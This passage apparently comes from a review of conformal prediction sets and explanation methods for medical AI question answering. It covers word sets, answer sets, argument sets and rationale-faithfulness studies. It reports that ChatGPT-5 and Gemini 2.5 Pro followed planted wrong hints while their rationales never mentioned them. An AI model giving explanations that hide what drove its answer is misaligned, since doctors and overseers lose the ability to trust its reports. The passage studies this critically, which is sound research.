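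Neither of the medical collections comes with marked words, so they don't fill the gap. MedExpQA's annotators linked passages of the doctors' explanations to the answer options they discuss, but not to words in the case.

One simple way to produce the reference words would be to mark every word that the question shares with its explanation. An example in the MedExpQA paper shows how badly this could work. A 30-year-old man has small reddish-purple lesions on his shins and hematuria (blood in the urine), and the question asks which statement about the suspected disease is false. The volunteer doctor recognises a form of kidney inflammation and explains that one option is false because it describes the wrong kidney syndrome. A clinician would very probably mark "hematuria" as essential, but the word does not appear in the explanation. Apart from common function words, the case and the explanation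 of the correct option share little more than "false", "range" and "case". Li and Huai may well have used a better procedure, but they don't describe it, so nobody can judge it.

The same explanation shows another problem with exam material. The doctor admits that the rejected option occurs in some rare cases, but adds that "in the MIR they do not ask about these rare cases" (the Spanish exam for resident doctors). This is good advice for a candidate, but a bad basis for deciding which findings matter when a patient may be one of the rare cases.

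Even with careful annotators, the loss gives every reference word equal weight. Suppose a pregnant woman has a fever, flank pain and burning when she urinates, and the doctor asks which antibiotic to give. Annotators mark "pregnant", "fever", "flank", "pain" and "burning". The loss is 0.2 whether the set leaves out "pregnant" or "burning". The remaining words still suggest a kidney infection if "burning" is missing, but a set without "pregnant" omits the reason to avoid several common antibiotics. The loss also depends on how many words the annotators marked. If they had marked ten, leaving out "pregnant" would give a loss of only 0.1.

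Giving important words more weight would help. If annotators gave "pregnant" a weight of 6 and the other four words a weight of 1 each, a set missing only "pregnant" would have a loss of 0.6. The proof would still work, because adding words could never raise the loss and the loss would stay between 0 and 1. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and the guarantee would still apply only to the average loss, so it would allow dangerous omissions in some cases.

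Selecting single words can also reverse their meaning. If a note says "no fever" and annotators mark only "fever", a set that contains "fever" without "no" gets full credit for that word. A doctor who looked only at the set would conclude that the patient has a fever. Calibrating on whole phrases would reduce this risk.

### From exam questions to hospital notes

The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. Exam questions differ greatly from hospital notes. An examiner selects a few relevant facts and arranges them so that one answer is best. For MedMCQA, Pal and colleagues then ran every question through a proofreading tool. A hospital note may contain abbreviations, text copied from earlier visits, old illnesses and long lists of symptoms the patient does not have. Doctors also choose when to consult a model. If they mostly do so when they are stuck,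 its cases will be harder than those of a random sample of the hospital's patients.

RULX, Li and Huai's method for noisy questions, covers only a small part of this:

| What changes after calibration | Why the old cutoff may fail | Does RULX cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor replaces a word with a synonym | The model may score the new wording differently | Yes, if the synonym is on the list and at most d words change |
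| Hospital notes take the place of exam questions | The notes are longer, less tidy and contain more irrelevant facts | No |
| The hospital serves a new population or sees a different mix of diseases | The scores may match the reference words less well for the new cases | No |
| The vendor updates the model | The new model may use the scale from 0 to 1 differently | No |
| The doctor leaves out a finding | The model scores an incomplete case | No |
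| A "no" disappears or attaches to the wrong symptom | The case now has a different meaning | No |

Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated conformal sets for them. Coverage met its target on new images from the same clinics but fell short on images from two others. After the researchers recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new clinics, coverage returned to its target. Coverage also fell short when they kept the original clinics but changed the proportion of images that contained tumours, so a hospital could lose the guarantee just because a disease became more common.

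Recalibration would work for word sets too, but people would have to mark the essential words in a new batch of local cases. Hullman and colleagues mention methods that give more weight to relevant calibration cases, which require some knowledge of how the cases have changed. They also mention methods that move the cutoff when recent sets have failed, which require finding out about failures promptly. Routine care reveals many mistaken diagnoses, but it doesn't reveal that a word set left out an essential word, so these failures are found only when somebody marks the case.

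The loss does not count findings that the doctor leaves out of the question. If the doctor never types "pregnant", annotators reading the question cannot mark it. The set may then contain every reference word and have a loss of zero, even though the fact that should decide the treatment is missing from the question, the answer and the explanation.

### What makes a set small

The size of a set depends partly on the setting α. Raising α raises the cutoff score, which leaves fewer words in the set. The same case might produce three words at α = 0.45 and ten at α = 0.10, even though the model's answer and scores are the same. A vendor could therefore make explanations shorter by choosing a higher α and tolerating more missed words.

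Set size also depends on how well the scores match the annotators' choices. If a model gives every word a score of 0.5, all the words enter the set together, so each set is the entire question. The loss is zero and the guarantee holds, even though the scores are useless. A model that reliably gives the reference words the highest scores can use a high cutoff and return short sets. At a fixed α, a smaller average set size over many cases therefore suggests more informative scores. This applies to the model as a whole and doesn't show that a small set is better than a large one from the same model.

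The size of a set also depends on the length of the case, because the same cutoff applies to every case. If about a tenth of words score above it, a 14-word question gives a set of one or two words and a 400-word note gives about 40. Two doctors could describe the same patient and get sets of very different sizes because one writes more.

For a single patient, a small explanation set is harder to interpret than a small answer set. A model's probabilities for competing diagnoses add up to 1, so a short list of diagnoses means that the model has concentrated its probability on them. Importance scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. With a cutoff of 0.6, a one-word set could mean that the model gave one word 0.95 and the others almost nothing, or that it gave every word a middling score and only one reached 0.61. If no word reaches the cutoff, the set is empty, and it would be strange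 to read this smallest possible set as a sign of confidence.

A guarantee about missed words also doesn't limit the number of irrelevant ones. In the knee question, "from" and "occurred" made up a third of the set, and adding every other irrelevant word in the question would not have changed the loss. In statistical terms, the guarantee concerns recall (the share of the reference words that the set finds), not precision (the share of the set that consists of reference words). Kuwahara and colleagues draw this distinction between their own method, which aims for recall, and an earlier one that aims for precision. Li and Huai confuse the two in their conclusion, where they describe the method as keeping "the expected fraction of non-ground-truth explanation tokens below a threshold", but their theorem limits only the share of reference words that the set leaves out.

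Calibrating on the share of irrelevant words would break the proof. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention a workaround, which is to replace such a loss with one that never rises as the set grows, by assigning each set the highest loss that it or any larger set would have. But the largest possible set is the whole question. If a 14-word question has four reference words, the other ten words, or 71% of the question, are irrelevant, so every set for that question would have a loss of at least 0.71, however good it was. If most questions were like this, no cutoff would satisfy an α of 0.45.

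### What a small set adds to the odds

A doctor may still hope that a small set makes the answer more likely to be right. Bayes' rule shows how much it could add. It combines the usual rate of right answers with how often small sets accompany right and wrong answers. The following figures are purely illustrative, since no study seems to have measured them for word sets. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that small sets occur with 60% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones:

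P(right, given a small set) = (0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.48 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.83

In 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set | 480 | 100 | 83% |
| Large set | 320 | 100 | 76% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |

A small set raises the probability that the answer is right from 80% to about 83%, which would rarely change what a doctor does. Half of the wrong answers also come with a small set, so a doctor who checked less carefully whenever the set was small would do so for 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers.

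How much a small set changes the probability of a right answer depends on the ratio between the two rates, here 0.6 to 0.5, or 1.2. To raise the probability to 95%, the ratio would have to be 4.75. Small sets would then accompany 60% of right answers but fewer than 13% of wrong ones. A model that relies on one striking word and ignores the rest might instead produce small sets mainly when it is wrong. If small sets occurred with 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a small set would lower the probability of a right answer to about 77%.

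Li and Huai could have checked this with the data they had. Their prompt produces an answer along with the scores, and both collections list the correct options, so they only needed to compare set sizes for right and wrong answers. They report neither this comparison nor how often the models were right.

The closest measurements are of sets of answers rather than explanations. In Mehrtens and colleagues' skin test, sets naming a single condition contained the correct one more often than the target required, so a small set was a good sign. They attribute this to the model's underlying confidence, because the conformal method does not control how accurate small sets are. They imagine two versions of a test for one disease, both with 90% coverage. In the first, 80% of patients get a single correct answer, 10% get a single wrong answer, and 10% get a set containing both possibilities. In the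 second, 90% get both possibilities and 10% get a single wrong answer, so every small set is wrong.

Testoni and Calixto's results also show that models with smaller sets are not always more reliable. They compared three models of similar size on questions with four options:

| Model | Average number of answers in the set | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.08 | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 1.18 | 93.8% |
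| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 1.40 | 90.1% |

Of the three models, the one with the smallest sets was the only one to miss the target. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. A hospital that chose the model with the smallest sets would therefore have picked the least reliable one. This comparison is between models, so it doesn't show whether smaller sets from the same model go with better answers.

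For deciding which answers to trust, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different technique, selective classification. It uses past cases to set a confidence threshold so that, with high probability, answers above it are right at a chosen rate. A person can review the answers below it. To use this with a language model, a hospital would need a good measure of the model's confidence in its answer, and word-importance scores do not provide one.

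## Would a set of diagnoses or of whole arguments help a doctor more?

A doctor who has to choose between diagnoses would probably learn more from a short set of diagnoses than from a set of words. For the injured football player, such a set might include a torn meniscus and a torn ligament, which the doctor could tell apart with a scan.

A set of whole arguments would contain several diagnoses, each with the reasoning behind it. In one, the twist of the knee might point to a torn meniscus, and in another, the blow from the side might point to a torn ligament. The doctor could check each step of the reasoning against the patient, which a bare list of diagnoses doesn't allow. In principle this is the most informative kind of set, but so far its guarantee depends on a crude test of what counts as good reasoning, and it has been tried only on questions about pictures.

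### Answer sets on medical exam questions

The usual way of building an answer set needs the model's probability for each option, which many commercial models don't reveal. In *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking the model the same question many times. For questions with four options, they sampled 20 answers and used each option's share as its probability. If 11 answers are A, six are B, three are C and none is D, the options get 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 and 0. Calibration then works as it did for pneumonia and heart failure.

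Ke and colleagues tested four small open models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model learns in training). They took 2,000 questions each from MedMCQA, from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and from MMLU, a general collection that includes some medical subjects. On MedMCQA, the sets had these average sizes:

| Model | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
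|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.57 | 2.58 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.00 | 1.91 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.17 |

At α = 0.1, three of the four models returned all four options, so a doctor would have learned nothing from their sets. On MedQA, all four models returned every option.

The set sizes jump because of the sampling. Suppose that on more than 10% of the calibration questions, none of the model's 20 answers is correct. Then no cutoff above zero can reach 90% coverage, so the cutoff drops to zero and every option enters every set, even for a question that the model answered the same way all 20 times. A stronger model gets all 20 answers wrong on fewer questions. The much larger models in Testoni and Calixto's tests averaged fewer than two answers per set with the same 90% target.

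Ke and colleagues' figures for MedMCQA at α = 0.1 don't support their conclusion that their sets consistently met the chosen error rates. The sets from the two Llama models missed the correct option in 13% to 20% of questions, above the 10% allowed. The Qwen models' sets never missed it because they contained every option. The results for the larger Llama model also contradict each other, since its sets reportedly averaged 4.00 options, which is all four, yet missed the correct one at least 13% of the time. Repeated sampling may still be a reasonable substitute for probabilities, but these results are weak evidence for it.

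Answer sets would also be harder to build in a clinic than for exam questions, because a doctor who asks what is wrong with a patient doesn't supply four options. The hospital would have to list possible diagnoses in advance or let the model propose them, and no cutoff can recover a diagnosis that the model never proposed. Doctors ask more often about treatment, and several treatments may be acceptable. The hospital would then have to decide whether a set succeeds when it contains any acceptable treatment or only when it contains the best one.

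### When a model should decline to answer

If a set contains every option, the doctor might be better off with no answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when a question lacks essential information. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most informative clue, and one with both changes. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose the clue and rewrite the question without it.

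The researchers also built answer sets with a 90% target. The next table gives results on AMBOSS for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Microsoft's open model Phi-4, when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning or worked examples:

| Version of the question | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: set size | Phi-4: correct | Phi-4: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.4% | 2.41 | 55.0% | 3.31 |
| Option to abstain added | 74.4% | 2.72 | 55.3% | 4.24 |
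| Clue removed | 60.1% | 3.28 | 44.6% | 3.93 |
| Both changes | 59.6% | 4.14 | 43.7% | 5.11 |

Without the clue, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, and its answer sets grew from an average of 2.41 options to 3.28. An answer set may grow when the doctor leaves out a key finding, because the remaining facts fit more answers. The doctor could take an unusually long set as a reason to check for missing information. This is an advantage over word sets, which give no sign that a key finding is missing.

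However, the researchers seem to have calibrated each version of the questions separately, so the cutoff for incomplete questions came from other incomplete questions. A hospital would more likely calibrate on complete cases. Its sets might then grow less when a doctor leaves out information, and might miss the right answer more often than the target allows.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option to abstain increases a model's uncertainty far more than a missing clue does. Part of that increase occurs because the new option gives each set one more possible member. In one setting, the sets of GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller OpenAI model, grew from an average of 5.71 options to 6.71, evidently because they contained every option both times. For GPT-4.1 in the table above, however, the missing clue enlarged the sets more than the new option did.

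GPT-4.1 never abstained on the AMBOSS questions, even when the clue was missing. The instructions may have discouraged abstention, since they stated that exactly one option was correct and asked for the model's best effort. The three other OpenAI models also have abstention rates of exactly zero, including GPT-4.1-nano, which answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly in one setting. Perhaps the scoring failed to register abstentions by these models.

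Alibaba's Qwen models did sometimes abstain. Human annotators judged that a clinician would hold back or ask for more information on 38 of 49 questions with a missing clue. (The paper doesn't state the annotators' qualifications.) The models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering made them slightly less likely to abstain. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a doctor using one of these models could not have taken an answer as a sign that the question contained enough information.

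### Sets of diagnoses and the judgment of experts

Exam questions have one official answer, but experts often disagree about the same patient or image. Ideally, a set of diagnoses would contain exactly the possibilities that experts take seriously. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, tested whether sets do this for Pap smears (cell samples for cervical cancer screening) from a hospital in rural Kenya. They used image classifiers instead of language models, but built the sets with standard conformal methods.

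Four experts each gave one label to 438 small images. The researchers merged some related labels, which left four categories: normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and artefact (a flaw in the sample or image). They combined three classifiers with three conformal methods and compared the resulting sets with the experts' labels.

At α = 0.05, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of the images, depending on the combination. Most combinations came close to the 95% target or exceeded it. The sets had 1.6 to 2.5 categories on average. But only 18% to 34% of the sets contained exactly the categories that the experts had chosen. On average, no expert had chosen 18% to 37% of the categories in a set. The sets also left out 21% to 32% of the categories that at least one expert had chosen. Hagos and colleagues warn that users who see the correct diagnosis in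 a set may assume that the others deserve attention too.

The size of a set was often a better guide to the experts' labels than its contents. With the best combination, the number of categories in the set matched the number of different expert labels for 93% of the images, but the categories matched for only 29%. A set of two could correctly suggest that experts would disagree without showing which two diagnoses they would give. With the worst combination, the number matched for only 58% of the images.

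The experts are an imperfect standard, too. Each could give only one label per image, so some of the categories that no expert chose may have been sensible second choices. The experts also agreed only modestly with each other, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Hagos and colleagues also tested the three classifiers on images unlike those they were trained on. Adding visual noise enlarged the sets for only one classifier. Images of bone marrow, for which none of the four diagnoses makes sense, also enlarged the sets for only one, a different one. A doctor therefore can't assume that the set will be large when a case is unlike the model's training images.

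### Do people decide better with answer sets?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 600 paid online participants from the general public, 450 in the main experiment and 150 in follow-up tests. Each person did one of three tasks: recognising everyday objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task in the main experiment, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers set the cutoffs so that the conformal sets would contain the right answer about as often as the lists of three.

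People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with lists of three on every task, though the differences were moderate. On the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The sets did not consistently save time. On two of the three tasks, the model's single best answer was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

People did better with smaller sets. When the researchers used a less efficient method that raised the average set on the emotion task from 2.49 labels to 2.77, their accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well with sets of a given size under both methods, but the less efficient method produced fewer single-label sets, on which people were most accurate.

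Sets from a poor model could also make people less accurate. The model had trouble with some objects, such as bandages and batteries, and people who saw its sets tended to recognise these less often than people who had no help. A doctor could face a similar problem with a disease the model handles badly, even if its sets are good on average.

The participants had an advantage that doctors usually lack, because the researchers told them how often the sets contained the right answer and showed them the correct answer after every question. In the photograph task, participants chose an answer from the conformal set 95% of the time, close to the stated coverage of 94%. A doctor may wait weeks to learn the correct diagnosis, or never learn it, and so has much less chance to discover how far to trust the sets.

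Since people benefited most from sets with one label, seeing only the model's best answer might have helped them just as much. Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw only the best answer, but Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) included one in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They analysed results from 599 of the 600 people they recruited online. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The first group saw no predictions, the second saw the model's best answer with its probability, the third its ten best answers with their probabilities, and the fourth a conformal set designed for 95% coverage.

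Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the best answer, 64% with the ten best and 66% with conformal sets. Having predictions mattered far more than their format. But the results differed greatly between kinds of images.

Four of each person's 16 images were similar to those used for calibration. When such an image was hard for the model, people with conformal sets chose the right label 74.2% of the time if the set was small (8.0 labels on average) and 52.8% of the time if it was large (51.5 labels). Longer lists take more effort to search, which may explain part of the gap. But the model also tends to produce larger sets for harder images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

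The other 12 images were unfamiliar, because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost. For the hard ones among these, accuracy was:

| Hard, unfamiliar images | No predictions | Best answer | Ten best answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| With larger sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

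In the first row, the model's best answer was wrong for every image, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no predictions. The conformal sets, however, had grown large enough to contain the right label for 90% of the images, and people did far better with them. In the second row, the sets contained the right label just as often, but people who saw them did no better than people who worked alone.

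The conformal guarantee did not apply to these unfamiliar images because they were not exchangeable with the clear images used for calibration. The sets happened to grow enough to keep their coverage high, but the sets for cervical cells show that this doesn't always happen.

When the unfamiliar images were easy for the model, conformal sets were the least helpful kind of prediction. People's accuracy was 79.5% with them, 85.7% with the model's ten best answers and 89.6% with its best answer alone, even though all three always included the right label. The conformal sets came without probabilities, which may have made it harder to pick the right label, and the extra labels probably distracted people. This suggests that a set of diagnoses is most useful to a doctor when the model's first choice is doubtful and the list is still short.

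Neither experiment tested word sets or recruited doctors to make medical decisions. A trained doctor can dismiss an absurd diagnosis more easily than an untrained person can dismiss one of a thousand labels. But training may not be enough, because in a radiology trial, lists of diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong answers.

### Sets of whole arguments

Li and colleagues' 2026 paper on reasoning models presents CoRAP (Conformal Reasoning-Answer Prediction), a method that builds sets of complete responses. Each response has a reasoning trace (the steps the model writes before it answers) and a final answer. A set succeeds if at least one of its responses has both the correct answer and an "admitted" trace, which is one that passes a chosen test of quality. A correct diagnosis with a rejected trace therefore doesn't count.

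The method samples up to 16 responses to a question, one after another, and applies three thresholds:

- The first decides which responses enter the set. It requires a minimum average log-probability per token, which roughly measures how likely the model was to write that text.
- The second applies the same measure to the best response in the set so far, usually with a stricter minimum.
- The third requires the model to give the final answer of that best response a high enough probability, given the reasoning that came before it.

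Sampling stops once the best response meets both the second and the third threshold, or after 16 responses. Neither measure assesses medical soundness, and a model may give a high probability to a common mistake. The calibration has to compensate by rejecting thresholds that fail too often on past questions.

The three thresholds can be combined in many ways. For each combination, the method counts failures on the calibration questions and calculates the probability of so few failures if the true failure rate were α. With 1,500 calibration questions and α = 0.4, a combination with a true failure rate of 40% would fail about 600 times. The probability that it would fail 560 times or fewer is about 2%.

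The method also has to allow for the number of combinations it tries, since one of them might look good by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted probability of a mistake, ε (epsilon), by the number of combinations. With ε = 0.2 and ten combinations, a combination passes only if its probability is 2% or less, so the one with 560 failures just passes. The method then picks the passing combination with the smallest sets. If none passes, it returns no set.

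The guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of calibration questions, the sets fail at a rate of at most α. This limit on the chance of a bad calibration is an advantage over Li and Huai's guarantee for words. But Li and colleagues use ε = 0.2 by default, which allows a one in five chance that the sets fail more often than α. With α = 0.4, even a successful calibration could leave 40% of patients with no acceptable argument in their sets.

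On arithmetic questions about pictures of simple shapes, CoRAP's sets averaged 2.76 responses at α = 0.4 with LMM-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model. A rival method, CP-Router, averaged 5.00 and exceeded the error limit in several tests, while CoRAP's average losses stayed within their limits. In another comparison, at ε = 0.2, CoRAP's sets averaged about 2.8 responses on the arithmetic and 6.5 on illustrated school science questions. If a set held six responses, a doctor would need much longer to read them as whole arguments than as diagnoses.

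A set may also contain fewer diagnoses than responses, because CoRAP doesn't remove repeated answers. Three responses could all name a torn meniscus, and a doctor might take them for three independent opinions, although one model produced them all and could make the same mistake each time. If the responses name different diagnoses, the set doesn't show which argument is acceptable.

The test for admitting a trace is the weakest part. Li and colleagues admitted a trace if its wording overlapped enough with a reference explanation. They required a score above 0.2 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference is "The potassium is high, so stop the spironolactone", and the model writes "The potassium is high, so continue the spironolactone". Seven of the eight words match in order, so the score is 0.875,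 but the second instruction is dangerous because spironolactone can raise potassium. The set succeeds only if the final answer is also correct, but a correct answer can follow a dangerous step.

A stricter test, such as having doctors judge whether each trace is medically sound, could replace this one without changing the proof. With 1,500 calibration questions and up to 16 responses each, doctors could have to make up to 24,000 judgments. In one of the paper's experiments, 300 calibration questions were enough to keep the average loss within its limit, but even that could require 4,800 judgments. A hospital could reduce the number by sampling fewer responses, at the risk of missing good ones.

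CoRAP also needs the probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because the company doesn't provide these probabilities. A vendor could therefore add word sets to such a model from the outside, but could not add CoRAP in its present form.

Li and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 11 billion parameters, none on medical questions. Their results show that the calibration can work for whole responses, but not how many arguments a doctor would have to read for a typical patient or whether reading them would improve the diagnosis.

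### Checking steps and claims one at a time

A method can remove the doubtful parts of one argument instead of offering several complete ones. It splits the model's answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a calibrated cutoff. The cutoff can ensure that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is true. Kuwahara and colleagues contrast their method with one of this kind.

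Deleting doubtful claims from a model's answer would suit a doctor who wants to copy a few reliable facts into a note. But the method can delete a true warning, such as one about an interaction between two drugs, without breaking its guarantee. Even an empty answer would satisfy the guarantee, because it contains no false claims. Deleting a step from an argument can also remove the reason for a later step. If the method removes "the patient's kidneys are failing" but keeps "so halve the dose", the doctor can no longer tell why the dose should change.

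Li and colleagues also offer a guarantee about reasoning steps, but only for steps in the model's training examples. They call it a "two-level guarantee" because it covers both the examples and the steps within them. When the original model's set fails on a question, their method looks for a small group of training examples, and of steps within them, that is enough to make the set succeed. In tests on the arithmetic questions, it found a sufficient group of steps in 87.5% of trials with one model and 75% with another; the required rate was 75%. A developer could use this to find out which training material matters, but it wouldn't help a doctor judge whether a step in the model's argument about a patient is correct.

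### Which set answers which question

The kinds of set differ in what the doctor can ask of them and in what remains for the doctor to find out:

| What the set contains | What the guarantee limits | Clinical question it can help with | What the doctor must still find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case | The average share of reference words that the set misses | Which facts in this case should I look at again? | Whether the answer is right, and whether the case description is complete |
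| Diagnoses or other answers | How often the set misses the correct answer | Which diagnoses should I still test for? | Which diagnosis is correct, and which ones are not worth pursuing |
| Whole arguments | How often the set lacks a correct answer with an admitted trace | Which lines of reasoning should I check against this patient? | Which argument is sound |
| Claims that remain after filtering | How often a false claim remains | Which statements in this answer can I rely on? | Whether the method removed something important |

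## Do the reasons a model gives show what drove its answer?

Sets of words or arguments would be more useful to a doctor if they showed what the model's answer depended on. Researchers can't look inside most commercial models, but they can change the question and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers can use a removal test to find cited reasons that made no difference to the answer. They delete a finding that the model cited and ask again. If a model diagnosed a torn meniscus and cited the lateral direction of the tackle, they would delete "lateral" and check whether the diagnosis stays the same. To find influences that the rationale leaves out, they can use a hint test, in which they add a remark that isn't part of the patient's case, such as "the correct answer is B". If the model then switches to B, the remark influenced it, and a faithful rationale would mention the remark.

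### Removing cited findings

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi and colleagues ran both tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For the removal test, each model gave an answer with up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words of the question it relied on. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only 10% to 12% of the steps, depending on the model.

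The researchers take this as a sign that the models often produce their reasons after the fact. They add that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this is true only of the rates, not of the number of answers. ChatGPT first answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. Removals changed 5% of the correct answers to wrong ones and 31% of the incorrect answers to right ones, or about 4.6 and 2.5 questions. Accuracy fell for all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, 89% to 84% for Gemini and 86% to 78% for Claude. (The paper's text gives a fall of one point for Claude, but the larger fall fits its other figures.) The high rate of corrections probably means that the models were unsure about the questions they got wrong, so almost any change could lead them to choose another option.

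### Planting a hint

The hint test gave much clearer results. The researchers added a line to each question stating which option was correct. When the line was true, the models chose the right answer 99% to 100% of the time. When it was false, this happened:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Rationale mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
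| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

In most of these cases the hint changed the answer, so a rationale that gives only medical reasons leaves out the main cause. The researchers searched the rationales automatically for phrases such as "based on the hint" and may have missed subtler mentions, but spot checks agreed with the search. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not its rationale mentioned the hint.

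A doctor who writes "I think this is gout, what do you advise?" also gives the model a hint. A model might follow this hint less often than a flat statement of the correct answer, because a suspicion is weaker. But the doctor would want to know whether the reply was an independent opinion or a repetition of their own guess, and they could not have learned this from the rationales of two of these models.

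Afolabi and colleagues also tried to influence the models more subtly by showing them three example questions whose correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of the later questions, so the examples had almost no effect for a rationale to reveal.

### What physicians and lay people noticed

The same researchers asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the models' answers to 30 health questions from an internet forum. The raters did not know which model had written which answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings included:

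| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the three models, while the lay people trusted them about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand (a correlation of −0.37).

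The physicians' ratings measure soundness, although the paper's abstract describes them as assessments of faithfulness. ChatGPT got the best ratings, yet it never mentioned the hints that had changed its answers.

### Six models and a newborn

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla and colleagues ran a larger removal test with 150 licensing questions and six models, including OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model MedGemma. Each model cited five clinical concepts for its answer, and the researchers removed the mention of one concept at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong.

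One of their examples shows how hard such figures are to interpret. A newborn girl has a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel overriding the two sides of her heart. Her mother has a history of lithium exposure and alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further evaluation would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone because it suspected DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosome deletion that can impair the parathyroid glands. The removals gave these results:

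| Concept the model cited | Where it comes from | Answer after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (jaw and palate) | The case | Same |
| Cardiac anomalies | The case | Different |
| Maternal substance use | The case | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | The model's own diagnosis | Different |
| Hypoparathyroidism | The model's own conclusion | Different |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the rationale scored 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the other two concepts post-hoc rationalisations.

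But two of the three supposedly genuine reasons are conclusions rather than findings. The case as printed doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome and includes low parathyroid hormone only as an answer option, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. Of the three concepts that come from the case, only the heart defect changed the answer.

The mother's history may also have belonged in the rationale. Doctors associate lithium in pregnancy with a malformed tricuspid valve, and another option described that defect. A careful rationale could mention lithium to rule out that option. Removing that detail would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the model had considered it.

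The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini reword the question in three ways, and one of the rewordings changed the answer to a different chromosome deletion. As printed, that version replaces the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features". Yet the answer had stayed the same when the researchers removed both findings from the question. If the answer is this sensitive to wording, the fact that it changed when they removed the heart defect doesn't prove that the heart defect was the reason for the original answer.

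This instability may also explain why wrong answers scored higher. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the share of runs that gave the same answer averaged between 73% and 96%, depending on the model. The more consistent a model was on a question, the less often a removal changed its answer (a correlation of −0.47). Wrong answers probably have lower confidence, and a low-confidence answer may change after almost any edit. The data also fit Bolla and colleagues' suggested explanation, that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and generate justifications for them afterwards.

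When the researchers compared the models with each other, pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. (Two lists of five concepts with one in common overlap by 11%, because they contain nine different concepts in total.) This comparison may exaggerate the disagreement, since even a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% from one run to the next, although its explanations stayed fairly similar in meaning. Perhaps the measure counts "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" as different concepts. Still, when two models give the same answer, a doctor shouldn't assume that they did so for the same reasons.

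### When several findings support the same diagnosis

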